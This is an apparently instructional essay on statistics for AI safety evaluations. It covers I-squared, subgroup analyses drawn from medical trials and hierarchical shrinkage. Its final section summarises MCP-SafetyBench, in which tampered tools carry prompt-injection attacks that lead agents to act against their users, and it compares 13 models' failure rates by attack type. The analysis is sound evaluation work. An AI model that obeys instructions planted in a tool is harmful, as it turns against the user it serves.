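I-squared doubles in the larger test, although the failure rates are identical in both tests, because it compares real differences with sampling error and so rises as samples grow. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) stresses that it is not an absolute measure of how much results differ, although many researchers read it that way. The standard deviation of the slices' true failure rates is a better measure of how far apart the slices are. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance and taking the square root gives about 4.4 percentage points for the larger test, which can be compared with a 3% limit.

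Q and I-squared are both unreliable when there are few slices. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) reports that Q has little power to detect even substantial differences among a small number of studies, and less still if one study is much larger than the others. I-squared is biased as well as imprecise. With seven studies, it averages 12% when there are no real differences and 52% when the true value is 80%. Von Hippel recommends publishing a confidence interval for I-squared, which in medical reviews typically runs from zero to about 60%.

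I-squared also depends on the formulas used to estimate the variances. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López obtained values from 47% to 94% using different formulas. Rare failures are another problem, because I-squared tends to be too low when there are few events, as *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* notes. Researchers typically count Q as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%, but *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* still calls the test "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies.

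### An exact test on the eight families

$Q$ has a worse problem in the eight-family example. Families B to H had no failures, so their estimated standard errors are zero and the formula divides by zero. Using the pooled rate of 1% to calculate every standard error avoids this and gives a $Q$ of 28.3 and a p-value of 0.0002. But the chi-squared approximation needs several expected failures in each slice, and here the expected number is only 0.5 per family.

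An exact calculation avoids the approximation. If all eight families had the same failure rate, the four failures would be equally likely to fall on any four of the 400 prompts. Wherever the first one falls, 49 of the remaining 399 prompts belong to the same family. The chance that the other three failures all land in that family is

$$\frac{49}{399}\times\frac{48}{398}\times\frac{47}{397}\approx 0.0018 .$$

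No arrangement of four failures is more concentrated than this, so the p-value is 0.0018. This is about nine times the figure from the approximation, but it is still strong evidence that the families differ, even though the pooled result passes. The calculation counts a cluster in any of the eight families, so it needs no further correction for nobody having predicted which would be worst.

The exact test assumes that the prompts are independent, so the p-value would be too low if the four failing prompts shared a template. The result also depends on only four failures. If one had been in another family, the p-value would have been 0.054. With only two failures in total, both would fall in the same family 12% of the time by chance, so no result could be significant. If the other families never failed, the test would detect the difference 77% of the time with a true failure rate of 8% in family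 A, but only 19% of the time with a true rate of 3%.

### How often each method goes wrong

Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, measured how often testing each subgroup separately suggests a false difference between subgroups. They simulated 100,000 two-subgroup trials for each combination of settings and analysed each trial with both an interaction test and separate tests. When the treatment worked equally well in both subgroups, or in neither, the interaction test found a false difference in 5% of trials, as expected. Separate tests suggested a false difference in 7% to 66% of trials, usually because the treatment effect was significant in only one subgroup.

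The rate was lowest, about 7%, when the treatment had no effect and the overall result was correctly not significant. When the treatment worked, the rate was much higher. Among trials that had 80% power and correctly found an overall effect, 57% had a significant result in only one of two equal subgroups. Each subgroup contains half the patients, which cuts its power to about 50%, so the two results are like two coin tosses and often differ. The 66% came from trials with only 50% power overall.

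Unequal subgroups make the problem worse. Among trials with 80% power that found an overall effect, 74% to 79% had a significant result in only one subgroup when one subgroup was five times as large as the other. Safety tests often have slices of very different sizes, so if a new model "improved significantly" in some categories but not in others, the difference may reflect little more than how many prompts each category has.

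### Why detecting a difference takes four times the data

The interaction test rarely gives false alarms, but it misses many real differences. Brookes and colleagues found that in a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect, the test had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 15 points in one subgroup and 5 in the other has such an interaction, because the average effect and the difference between subgroups are both 10 points.

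The reason is that subtracting two estimates keeps the noise in both, whereas averaging them cancels some of it. If each subgroup's estimate has variance $v$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}\right)=\frac{v}{2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(d_1-d_2)=2v .$$

The difference has four times the variance of the average. Since variance falls in proportion to sample size, estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many patients. If the interaction is a fraction $\psi$ of the overall effect, detecting it with the same power takes $4/\psi^2$ times as many patients, which is 16 times as many for an interaction half as large and 100 times for one a fifth as large. The simulations gave matching results, with factors of about 4 for an interaction as large as the overall effect, about 16 for one half as large, and 100 or more for those below a fifth. Brookes and colleagues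 consider small interactions much more likely in practice than large ones.

The same reasoning applies to safety evaluations. As described earlier, Kaur calculated that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model. If the fall were really 0.75 points in one half of the test and 0.25 in the other, detecting that difference would take roughly 14,700 prompts per model. Comparing a slice that has a share $w$ of the prompts with the rest multiplies the required number by $1/[w(1-w)]$. For one family in eight, that factor is about nine, so detecting a half-point difference from the other seven would take roughly 34,000 prompts per model.

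### Why a non-significant test doesn't justify pooling

With so little power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the slices are alike. Brookes and colleagues advise caution about any apparent lack of difference unless the researchers designed the study to detect a difference. In the safeguard example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between English and Swahili runs from −3.3 to 7.3 percentage points. The safeguard could therefore work somewhat better in Swahili, or better in English by more than its average effect of four points.

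To claim that two slices are alike, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If a difference of two points matters, the safeguard test is far too small to support such a claim.

The choice between a pooled and a worst-slice criterion should depend on the claim, not on whether a heterogeneity test is significant. Pooling the results whenever the test is not significant would reward developers for running small tests, as the "no slice shown to fail" rule does. If the developer claims that every family meets the limit, a non-significant Q does not provide the evidence needed for each family.

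### Differences in size, direction and relation to the limit

Slices can differ in ways that matter little. In 1985, Gail and Simon distinguished two kinds of interaction between a treatment and patient subgroups. In a non-crossover interaction, the treatment helps every subgroup, but some more than others. In a crossover, or qualitative, interaction, it helps some and harms others. Crossover interactions are usually more important, because doctors should then treat the subgroups differently. Claude Opus 5.5's mix of safety gains and losses, described earlier, is a crossover pattern.

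Gail and Simon's test checks whether such a reversal could be chance. If $d_k$ is the change in the failure rate in slice $k$, the evaluator adds up the evidence for improvements and for declines separately:

$$Q^-=\sum_{d_k<0}\frac{d_k^2}{SE_k^2},\qquad Q^+=\sum_{d_k>0}\frac{d_k^2}{SE_k^2} .$$

The test finds a reversal only if the smaller of the two sums exceeds a critical value, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two slices and 4.23 for three. Suppose a model improves by 3 standard errors in one slice and gets worse by 1.2 and 1.0 in two others. Then $Q^-$ is 9.0 and $Q^+$ is 2.4, which is below 4.23, so the declines could be due to chance. *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes a version based on differences in risk, which suits failure rates.

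Whether effects differ in size can depend on whether researchers measure them in absolute or relative terms. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which a risk factor adds five percentage points to the risk in each of two groups, but doubles the risk in one and raises it by only a third in the other. Effects in opposite directions differ on both scales. A failure limit applies to the absolute rate.

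A safety decision usually depends on whether any slice exceeds the limit, whereas a heterogeneity test checks whether the slices differ from each other. The eight families almost certainly differ (p = 0.0018), but the evidence that family A exceeds the 3% limit falls just short of significance (p = 0.063). With 100,000 prompts per slice, failure rates of 0.5% and 0.6% differ significantly, but both are far below the limit. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, a paper on rating medical evidence, criticises both Q and I-squared for ignoring decision thresholds and describes newer indices that include them.

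A heterogeneity test still helps the developer decide whether to look for a cause specific to family A, but it can't replace comparing each slice with the limit.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a compromise between estimating each slice's failure rate separately and using the overall average for every slice. It assumes that the true rates come from a common distribution and uses data from all the slices to estimate each one. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Estimates for small slices move the most because those slices have the least data. Shrinkage also helps correct the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst of several noisy results.

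The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this purpose. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a family of models whose simplest version has the form

$$x_k\sim\mathrm{Bin}(n_k,p_k),\qquad \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\theta_k,\qquad \theta_k\sim N(\mu,\sigma),$$

where $x_k$ is the number of correct answers (or failures) among $n_k$ prompts. The first step describes sampling noise, the second puts the rate on a scale without upper or lower limits, and the third links the slices. If $\sigma$ is zero, all slices have the same rate, and if it is very large, they are nearly separate. The user specifies a prior distribution for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the results, and the software combines it with the data.

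Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%, whereas the hierarchical model gives a score midway between the two domain scores. The team considers the midpoint more intuitive, but it gives both domains equal weight, which a developer would have to justify like any other choice of weights. The approach can also handle slices in which a model always succeeds or always fails. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, reports that the approach handled such tasks in a test of AI agents.

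The team also proposes treating two models as performing equally well if the 95% interval of one lies entirely inside the other's. This seems too generous when one of the samples is small. A slice with 20 failures in 400 prompts has an interval of roughly 3% to 8%, and one with a single failure in 20 has an interval of roughly 1% to 24%. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, although the second slice could be failing several times as often.

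### How far to shrink family A

A simpler model shows how much the prior matters in the eight-family example. A beta prior, written Beta($a$, $b$), has the same effect on the estimate as adding $a+b$ imaginary prompts with $a$ failures:

$$\text{estimated failure rate}=\frac{x_k+a}{n_k+a+b} .$$

Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.2, 19.8) both have a mean of 1%, the pooled rate in the test, but rates vary more across families under the second.

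| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.2, 19.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary prompts added | 100 | 20 |
| Share of families expected to fail more than 8% of the time | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 46 |
| Estimate for family A (raw rate 8%) | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Probability that family A exceeds the 3% limit | 54% | 87% |
| Estimate for each of families B to H (raw rate 0%) | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Family A looks like a borderline case that had bad luck under the first prior, but it is probably well over the limit under the second. The two columns differ only in the assumption about families in general.

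Critics can reasonably object that shrinkage will hide the slice a safety test is meant to find. If a model reliably refuses harmful requests in seven families but has a serious gap in an eighth, shrinkage would pull the eighth family's estimated failure rate down toward the others. Shrinkage also assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, which is doubtful if an evaluator already has reason to think that one family is different, for example because it uses a new method of attack.

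The data can help choose the prior. The results for the eight families are about five times as probable under Beta(0.2, 19.8) as under Beta(1, 99), because Beta(1, 99) gives little probability to a failure rate as high as family A's. An evaluator who initially considered the two priors equally likely would estimate family A's failure rate at about 5.6%. Shrinkage also decreases with more data. If family A had 40 failures in 500 prompts, the estimates would be 6.8% under Beta(1, 99) and 7.7% under Beta(0.2, 19.8), close to the raw 8%.

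Luettgau and colleagues answer the broader complaint that priors are subjective by noting that researchers must state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it. That check matters for their own example, whose prior puts $\sigma$ below about 0.2 with 95% probability. The thousands of questions in their test easily outweighed this assumption, but the same prior could be a serious mistake in a test of rare failures with 50 prompts per family. With an average failure rate of 1% and a $\sigma$ of 0.2, a family one standard deviation worse than average would fail only 1.2% of the time, so a true rate of 8% would be almost impossible under the model.

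*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software library evalstats, uses conventional rather than Bayesian methods, but it describes a Bayesian version as an exciting direction for future work.

For an acceptance decision, the greater danger may be that shrinkage makes untested families look safe. Under Beta(1, 99), the upper 95% bound for a family with no failures in 50 prompts is 2.0%, compared with 5.8% from its own data. All seven clean families would therefore be "shown to pass" the 3% limit. So would a family with no prompts at all, because the prior alone gives an upper bound of 2.98%. Developers can use shrunken estimates to decide which families to investigate first, but a claim that every family passes should rest on each family's own results unless independent evidence supports the prior.

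## Judging an apparent exception: the record of medical subgroup findings

The exact test gave a p-value of 0.0018 for the difference between family A and the other seven families. Medical researchers have seen subgroup findings almost that strong disappear when retested. Their experience helps an evaluator judge how much to trust an apparent exception and what to check before acting on it.

### Aspirin and the star signs

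ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, tested aspirin in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin had died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 others (11.8%). The Lancet also wanted to print a table of subgroup results. Cates writes in *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* that the investigators agreed on condition that the first line compared patients by star sign.

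Peto describes how they produced that line. They calculated aspirin's apparent effect for each of the 12 signs, picked the signs where it looked least promising, and combined them. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Among all the others, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without it. Aspirin also seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

Chance easily produces results like these. Even if aspirin helps everyone equally, a star-sign group of average size (about 1,430 patients) has about a 7% chance of showing no benefit. With 12 such groups, the chance that at least one shows no benefit is about 56%.

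An interaction test alone would not have caught the error. The ISIS-2 report, quoted in SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, gives a 9% increase in deaths for Gemini and Libra, with a standard error of 13 points, and a 28% reduction for the other signs, with a standard error of 5. The difference between the two groups has a $z$ of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.008, which would be impressive if someone had named those two signs in advance. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, so the p-value would have to be below about 0.0008 to pass a Bonferroni correction.

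The investigators intended the star signs as a warning, but a similar finding about sex affected real patients. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 people with a recent transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. Aspirin did not appear to prevent strokes in the 179 women, and the FDA approved it for this purpose only in men until 1998. Later studies did not reproduce the difference between men and women, according to *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging subgroup claims (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020).

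### Amlodipine in heart failure

The PRAISE trial is a harder case because its investigators avoided the obvious mistakes. They randomly assigned 1,153 patients with severe heart failure to a placebo or to amlodipine, a drug that relaxes blood vessels. They planned in advance to compare patients whose heart failure came from coronary artery disease (ischaemic) with those for whom it had another cause (non-ischaemic). They also balanced the treatments within each group.

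Overall, 39% of the amlodipine patients died or were hospitalised with a major cardiovascular problem, compared with 42% of the placebo patients (p = 0.31). In the non-ischaemic group, however, amlodipine appeared to cut deaths by 46% (95% confidence interval 21% to 63%; Freemantle, 2001, *Interpreting the results of secondary end points and subgroup analyses*). The investigators thought the benefit was probably real, because they had planned the comparison and the two groups differed significantly.

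Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026), in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, give the interaction p-value as 0.004. They also recall a proposed explanation that non-ischaemic patients might have spasms in the heart's small blood vessels, which amlodipine could relieve. They now call this mechanism "imagined".

PRAISE-2 tested the finding in 1,654 non-ischaemic patients, with the same protocol, dose and group of investigators. Over a median of 33 months, 278 patients died on amlodipine and 262 on the placebo. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports a hazard ratio of 1.09, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.29. The hazard ratio here is the death rate on amlodipine divided by the death rate on the placebo, so 1 means no difference and the earlier 46% reduction corresponds to 0.54. Combining the non-ischaemic patients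 from both trials gives 0.97. That figure probably still overstates the drug's benefit, since it includes the lucky result that prompted the second trial.

The number of comparisons within PRAISE doesn't fully explain the false finding, because the investigators had singled out this one as the most important. But researchers run many trials, and in a few of them a planned subgroup analysis will by chance produce a significant and plausible finding, the kind that doctors are most likely to believe.

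Packer and colleagues give three more examples from heart-failure trials that found no overall benefit. Perindopril appeared to cut risk by 62% in patients who had previously had a heart attack (interaction p = 0.034), praliciguat appeared to help younger patients (p = 0.004), and inorganic nitrite appeared to help patients with an irregular heartbeat (p = 0.02). The investigators had planned all three comparisons, and later trials confirmed none of them. Some of those later trials tested a related drug instead of the same one, which makes them weaker evidence than PRAISE-2. Packer and colleagues would place some trust in a subgroup finding only if the treatment worked overall and the same difference appeared consistently in later trials.

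### Retests in stomach cancer and stroke

The ARTIST trial compared two treatments after surgery for stomach cancer, chemotherapy alone and chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy. Disease-free survival did not differ overall. Adding radiotherapy seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, but *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) notes that this claim relied on a p-value from within the subgroup. The ARTIST investigators reported no interaction test and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A later trial, ARTIST 2, compared the treatments in patients with affected lymph nodes and found no difference in efficacy.

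*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five stroke treatments that failed overall but appeared to work in one subgroup. Researchers then ran a second trial of each treatment on that kind of patient. The table gives odds ratios for a poor outcome unless marked otherwise, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

| Treatment | Apparent exception | First trial, in that subgroup | Second trial |
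|---|---|---|---|
| Piracetam | Treatment within 7 hours | Not significant (p = 0.07) | Stopped early as futile, never published |
| Clomethiazole | Severe strokes | 0.62 | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | Bleeding near the surface | 0.69 | 0.86 (0.62 to 1.20) |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treatment within 6 hours | 0.51 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Nerinetide | No clot-dissolving drug | 0.85 | Poor outcome in 54.6%, against 54.3% on placebo |

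The piracetam investigators had planned to group patients using a six-hour cutoff for treatment. When treatment within six hours showed no benefit, they reported results for a seven-hour cutoff. Glyceryl trinitrate had much better support, including animal studies, a pilot trial and a meta-analysis. But its promising subgroup contained only about 7% of the first trial's 4,011 patients and was one of 15 tested. Bath and colleagues calculate that 15 tests have about a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

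The evidence on surgery is less clear. The results of both trials were in the same direction, and pooling the patients whose bleeding was near the surface gives an odds ratio of 0.78 (0.61 to 1.00). A recent trial of less invasive surgery had compatible results. Bath and colleagues chose these five treatments as illustrations, so the table can't show what share of all subgroup findings fail, although they know of no stroke trial in which this approach succeeded.

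### How often subgroup claims hold up

In the abstracts of 64 randomised trials, investigators made 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in different subgroups. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the investigators had planned the analysis in advance for 13 and adjusted for multiple testing in one. Other researchers later retested five of the 46, and none of the retests found a significant difference between subgroups.

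Five retests are too few to show that nearly all such findings are false. No successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, by the formula for a clean run of prompts ($1-0.05^{1/5}$). Some retests may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The firmer result is that 71 of the 117 claims (61%) lacked support even in the trial that produced them.

Sherry and colleagues surveyed 379 cancer trials that reported subgroup analyses, with 331,653 patients. The investigators evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, but most of the trials reported no interaction test, and only one corrected for multiple testing. Even if every treatment worked equally well in all subgroups, 4,148 interaction tests at the 5% level would produce about 207 significant results.

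Investigators in 55 of the trials claimed 101 subgroup differences. A single reviewer used the questions in the ICEMAN manual to rate the credibility of 94 claims as low or very low, seven as moderate and none as high. A low rating means the evidence is poor, so some of those claims may still be true.

Researchers whose trials had failed to show the main benefit ran about two more subgroup analyses, on average, than other researchers. They also had about 4.5 times the odds of claiming a difference between subgroups without an interaction test. A developer whose model fails a pooled criterion has a similar incentive to look for slices that pass.

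### The case for using subgroups anyway

In a pair of articles from 2000, two doctors disagreed about whether to use subgroup results in treating patients. Sleight (2000), in *Subgroup analyses in clinical trials*, thought it safer to apply a trial's overall proportional effect to each kind of patient's risk. If a drug cuts deaths by a fifth, a 20% risk of dying falls by four percentage points, while a 4% risk falls by less than one. Doctors can then treat the two patients differently without claiming that the drug works better in either. Sleight also warned that people can usually find a plausible explanation for a chance result.

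Julian (2000), in *A subversive view of subsets*, worried more about what averages hide. A 1986 analysis of 27,536 heart-attack patients suggested that early beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, saved six lives per 1,000 patients. Guidelines then recommended them for everyone who could safely take them. A 1999 analysis of 29,260 patients found no significant benefit, so by the same logic nobody should get them. Julian found this absurd and wanted doctors to look for subgroups that made biological sense, for example by considering blood pressure, even if the statistical support was imperfect. But Julian agreed that searching by computer for significant subgroups, as with the star signs, was wrong.

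Julian was right that a weak average can combine patients who benefit with patients who don't, but it is hard to identify those who benefit. Experts found the biological explanations for the amlodipine and glyceryl trinitrate subgroup findings persuasive, so plausibility seems a poor substitute for a second trial. Freemantle suggested that subgroup results may be the best available guide for an individual patient, but that health policy, which is hard to reverse, should rely on the main outcomes that investigators chose in advance.

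Some exceptions are well supported. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. Compared with patients who didn't get the drug, those treated within an hour of injury had 0.68 times the risk of bleeding to death. The ratio was 0.79 for treatment between one and three hours, and 1.44 for later treatment. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001. An average over all patients would hide the possibility that late treatment does harm.

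*Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses* (Burke, Sussman and colleagues, 2015) lists others. Surgery to clear a neck artery has a larger effect when the artery is severely narrowed, and restoring blood flow after a stroke or heart attack works better when doctors do it sooner. Researchers expected both differences before they found them. They had little reason to expect that people with diabetes would do better with bypass surgery than with procedures to widen the arteries from inside. An exploratory analysis of a trial called BARI suggested this, and Burke and colleagues think the balance of evidence now supports it. Researchers would have missed this finding if they had followed a rule against ever looking at unplanned subgroups.

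### Five questions about an exception

The ICEMAN questions are a procedure based on this experience. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), by the same team as the manual, describes how experts reduced 36 published criteria to five questions for single trials. Each question has four possible answers, ordered from least to most credible. The table applies the questions to family A.

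| Question | What makes a claim more credible | Family A |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | A prediction in a protocol written beforehand | Nobody predicted that A would be worst |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | A significant difference in a related trial | None so far; tests of earlier models could provide some |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | A p-value of 0.005 or less | 0.0018 |
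| Did they test few characteristics, or allow for the number tested? | A small number, or a correction | The exact test allows for all eight families |
| If they divided a continuous scale, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | No convenient choice of where to divide | Not applicable, unless the families divide a scale such as prompt length |

PRAISE is weak on the first question. Its investigators had divided patients by the cause of heart failure before the trial, but Schandelmaier and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean that anyone predicted which group would benefit more. They consider a plan that specifies a characteristic but no direction of effect little better than no hypothesis. The fifth question would flag the change in piracetam's time cutoff from six hours to seven.

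The reviewer then gives an overall rating. Very low credibility means roughly a less than 25% chance that the difference is real, low means 25–50%, moderate means 51–75%, and high means more than 75%. The p-value question counts no more than the others, so family A's strong result doesn't make up for the lack of a prediction or earlier evidence. If family A's result were a medical claim, its credibility would probably be rated low or moderate. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the p-value thresholds by compromise and have not checked the probabilities against enough retests.

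Reviewers can answer these questions only if researchers report what they did. Under CONSORT 2025, the current checklist for reporting randomised trials, researchers should describe their subgroup analyses and separate the planned ones from those they added later. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that they provide access to the protocol and statistical plan, report important changes, and discuss multiplicity as a limitation where relevant.

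CONSORT is a reporting standard, so investigators who test 50 unplanned subgroups can comply by saying so. The equivalent for a model's safety report would be a list of all the slices the developer examined, each marked as planned or discovered. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a single bad slice came from eight comparisons or 800.

### How likely was the exception beforehand?

Burke and colleagues treat a subgroup analysis like a medical test for a rare disease. When few patients have the disease, most positive results are false alarms. When few subgroup differences are real, most significant ones are false too. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that a particular difference is real, and $\alpha$ is the significance level, then after a significant interaction test

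$$\text{odds that the difference is real}=\frac{\text{power}}{\alpha}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Subgroup analyses often have only about 20% power, which is consistent with Brookes and colleagues' simulations. At the 5% significance level, a positive result then multiplies the odds that the difference is real by four. A prior probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or a 17% chance. A prior of 20% rises to 50%, and a prior of 50% rises to 80%. With 80% power, a prior of 20% rises to 80%.

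On this basis, Burke and colleagues recommend including no more than one or two subgroup comparisons in a trial's main analysis, each with a prior probability of at least 20% and preferably above 50%. With a prior of 20% and 80% power, the chance that all the positive findings are real falls from 80% for one comparison to 38% for ten uncorrected comparisons.

Choosing the prior is the hard part. Burke and colleagues suggest about 5% as a generous figure for the average published subgroup analysis, because 83 of roughly 1,200 analyses (7%) were positive and chance alone would produce 5%. That estimate depends on power. If the analyses had only 20% power, the same count would fit a prior of about 13%, and a positive finding would have a 37% chance of being real instead of the 17% implied by a 5% prior. Either way, most of the positive findings would be false.

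A second test can substantially change the probability that a finding is real, even when the prior is low. Suppose a finding has a 17% chance of being real, and the researchers run a new test with 80% power at the 5% level. A significant result multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability to 77%. A non-significant result lowers it from 17% to 4%.

### Applying the record to AI models

The statistical lessons apply to model evaluations. An evaluator can probably think of a reason for any slice that looks bad by chance. Family A might use unusual wording, or involve a topic that was rare in the training data. Such explanations deserve the same suspicion as the blood-vessel spasm explanation in PRAISE if the evaluator thought of them only after seeing the four failures.

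Medicine's scepticism applies more to some claims about slices than to others. Most of the failed findings were claims that a treatment's effect differed between groups. Doctors readily accept that the underlying risks differ, for instance that older patients die more often after a heart attack. The 3% limit applies to family A's own failure rate, which is more like an underlying risk. A claim that the model fails more often in Swahili than in English should therefore have a higher prior than a claim that a safeguard reduces failures less in Swahili, which resembles the claims that failed in medicine. Large differences in failure rates between slices are common in models, as with Claude Haiku's results on one-step and three-step questions.

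Retesting with new prompts also takes much less time and money than running another trial with patients. PRAISE-2 enrolled 1,654 seriously ill people and took nearly three years. An evaluator could retest family A with 130 new prompts and conclude that it exceeds the 3% limit if at least eight fail. A family with a true failure rate of 8% would produce that result 82% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would do so about 4% of the time. Retesting costs more when specialists have to grade the answers, as they might for questions about biological weapons. The evaluator should fix the number of prompts and the cut-off in advance.

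Another difference is that attackers can exploit a weakness in family A by moving their requests there, whereas patients can't change their star sign. The medical comparison is closer for accidental errors, because users don't seek those out.

Finally, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let $r$ be the cost of missing a real exception divided by the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the exception is real exceeds

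$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If acting on a false finding is as bad as ignoring a real one, the threshold is 50%, and a doctor should not change treatment because of a finding with a 17% chance of being real. If missing a dangerous weakness in a model is ten times as bad as delaying its release for a retest, the threshold is 9%, so the same 17% chance justifies the delay. A non-significant retest would lower the probability to 4%, and the developer could then release the model.

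The ratio depends on what the developer does about the exception. Running 130 more prompts takes little effort. Blocking a whole category of requests, or withdrawing the model from speakers of one language, could deprive many people of something useful because of a chance result, as happened to women who could have taken aspirin. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence for a lasting restriction than for a retest.

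## How the choice changes verdicts on model safety

AI agents often rely on tools built by outsiders, such as a search service or a file manager. An attacker who tampers with one can make the agent act against its user. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks succeed against agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. They gave 13 models the same 245 tasks, each containing one attack, and sorted the attacks into 20 types.

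On average, the attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. Qwen3-235B had the lowest average rate, 30%, and o4-mini the highest, 48%. For each of the 13 models, the rates for individual attack types ranged from 0% to 100%. The models date from 2025, so the figures don't cover the latest ones, but they are detailed enough to show how much the acceptance rule matters.

### A 13-way tie

Ranking the 13 models by their worst attack type doesn't work, because they all tie at a 100% failure rate. The tie comes from identity spoofing, which has a single test case that every model failed. Attack types have between one and 31 cases, and only five have more than 20. These counts are inferred from the published percentages (43.48%, for example, is 10 of 23).

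An evaluator therefore has to decide how many cases a type needs to count. The table ranks the models by their average rate, their worst rate among the five largest types, and their worst rate among the 11 types with at least ten cases. Ranks are in brackets, and lower rates are better.

| Model | All attacks | Worst of 5 types | Worst of 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.8% (1) | 34.8% (2) | 75.0% (2) |
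| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% (2) | 30.4% (1) | 91.7% (6=) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.1% (3) | 56.5% (7) | 91.7% (6=) |
| GPT-5 | 37.6% (4=) | 43.5% (3) | 91.7% (6=) |
| Kimi K2 | 37.6% (4=) | 54.5% (6) | 100% (10=) |
| Grok 4 | 40.4% (6) | 52.2% (5) | 72.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.8% (7) | 68.2% (9=) | 100% (10=) |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% (8) | 77.3% (11) | 77.3% (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.4% (9) | 78.3% (12) | 90.9% (4=) |
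| GLM-4.5 | 42.9% (10) | 47.8% (4) | 100% (10=) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% (11) | 65.2% (8) | 90.9% (4=) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% (12) | 68.2% (9=) | 91.7% (6=) |
| o4-mini | 48.2% (13) | 83.9% (13) | 100% (10=) |

When the models are ranked by their worst rate on the five largest types, every model except o4-mini changes place. GLM-4.5 rises from tenth to fourth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from third to seventh. Adding six smaller types changes the order again. GPT-4o's worst rate stays at 77.3%, but it moves from eleventh to third because most of the other models do even worse on one of the smaller types.

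The samples are too small to support most of these moves. GLM-4.5 overtakes Claude 3.7 Sonnet by two cases, with 11 failures against 13, each out of 23. Claude's lead on the average is 24 cases out of 245, which is better evidence (p ≈ 0.03 if the results are independent) but would not be significant after correcting for the 78 possible pairs of models. In the last column, a single case separates the models in sixth place from those in tenth. The overall gap between Qwen3 and o4-mini is much better supported (p < 0.0001).

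In command injection, the largest attack type, o4-mini failed 26 of 31 cases, while no other model failed more than ten. The difference (p ≈ 0.00008) remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 260 combinations of model and attack type. This one serious weakness gives o4-mini the worst average of the 13 models. Without those 31 cases, it would rank seventh.

The choice of slices matters as much as the choice of rule. Zong and colleagues also divided the 245 tasks into five domains, such as financial analysis and web search, with 30 to 56 cases in each. Each model's rank by its worst domain is within two places of its rank by average. A developer could truthfully report that a worst-slice check hardly changed the ranking, but that result would apply only to slices that don't separate the attacks that usually work from those that rarely do.

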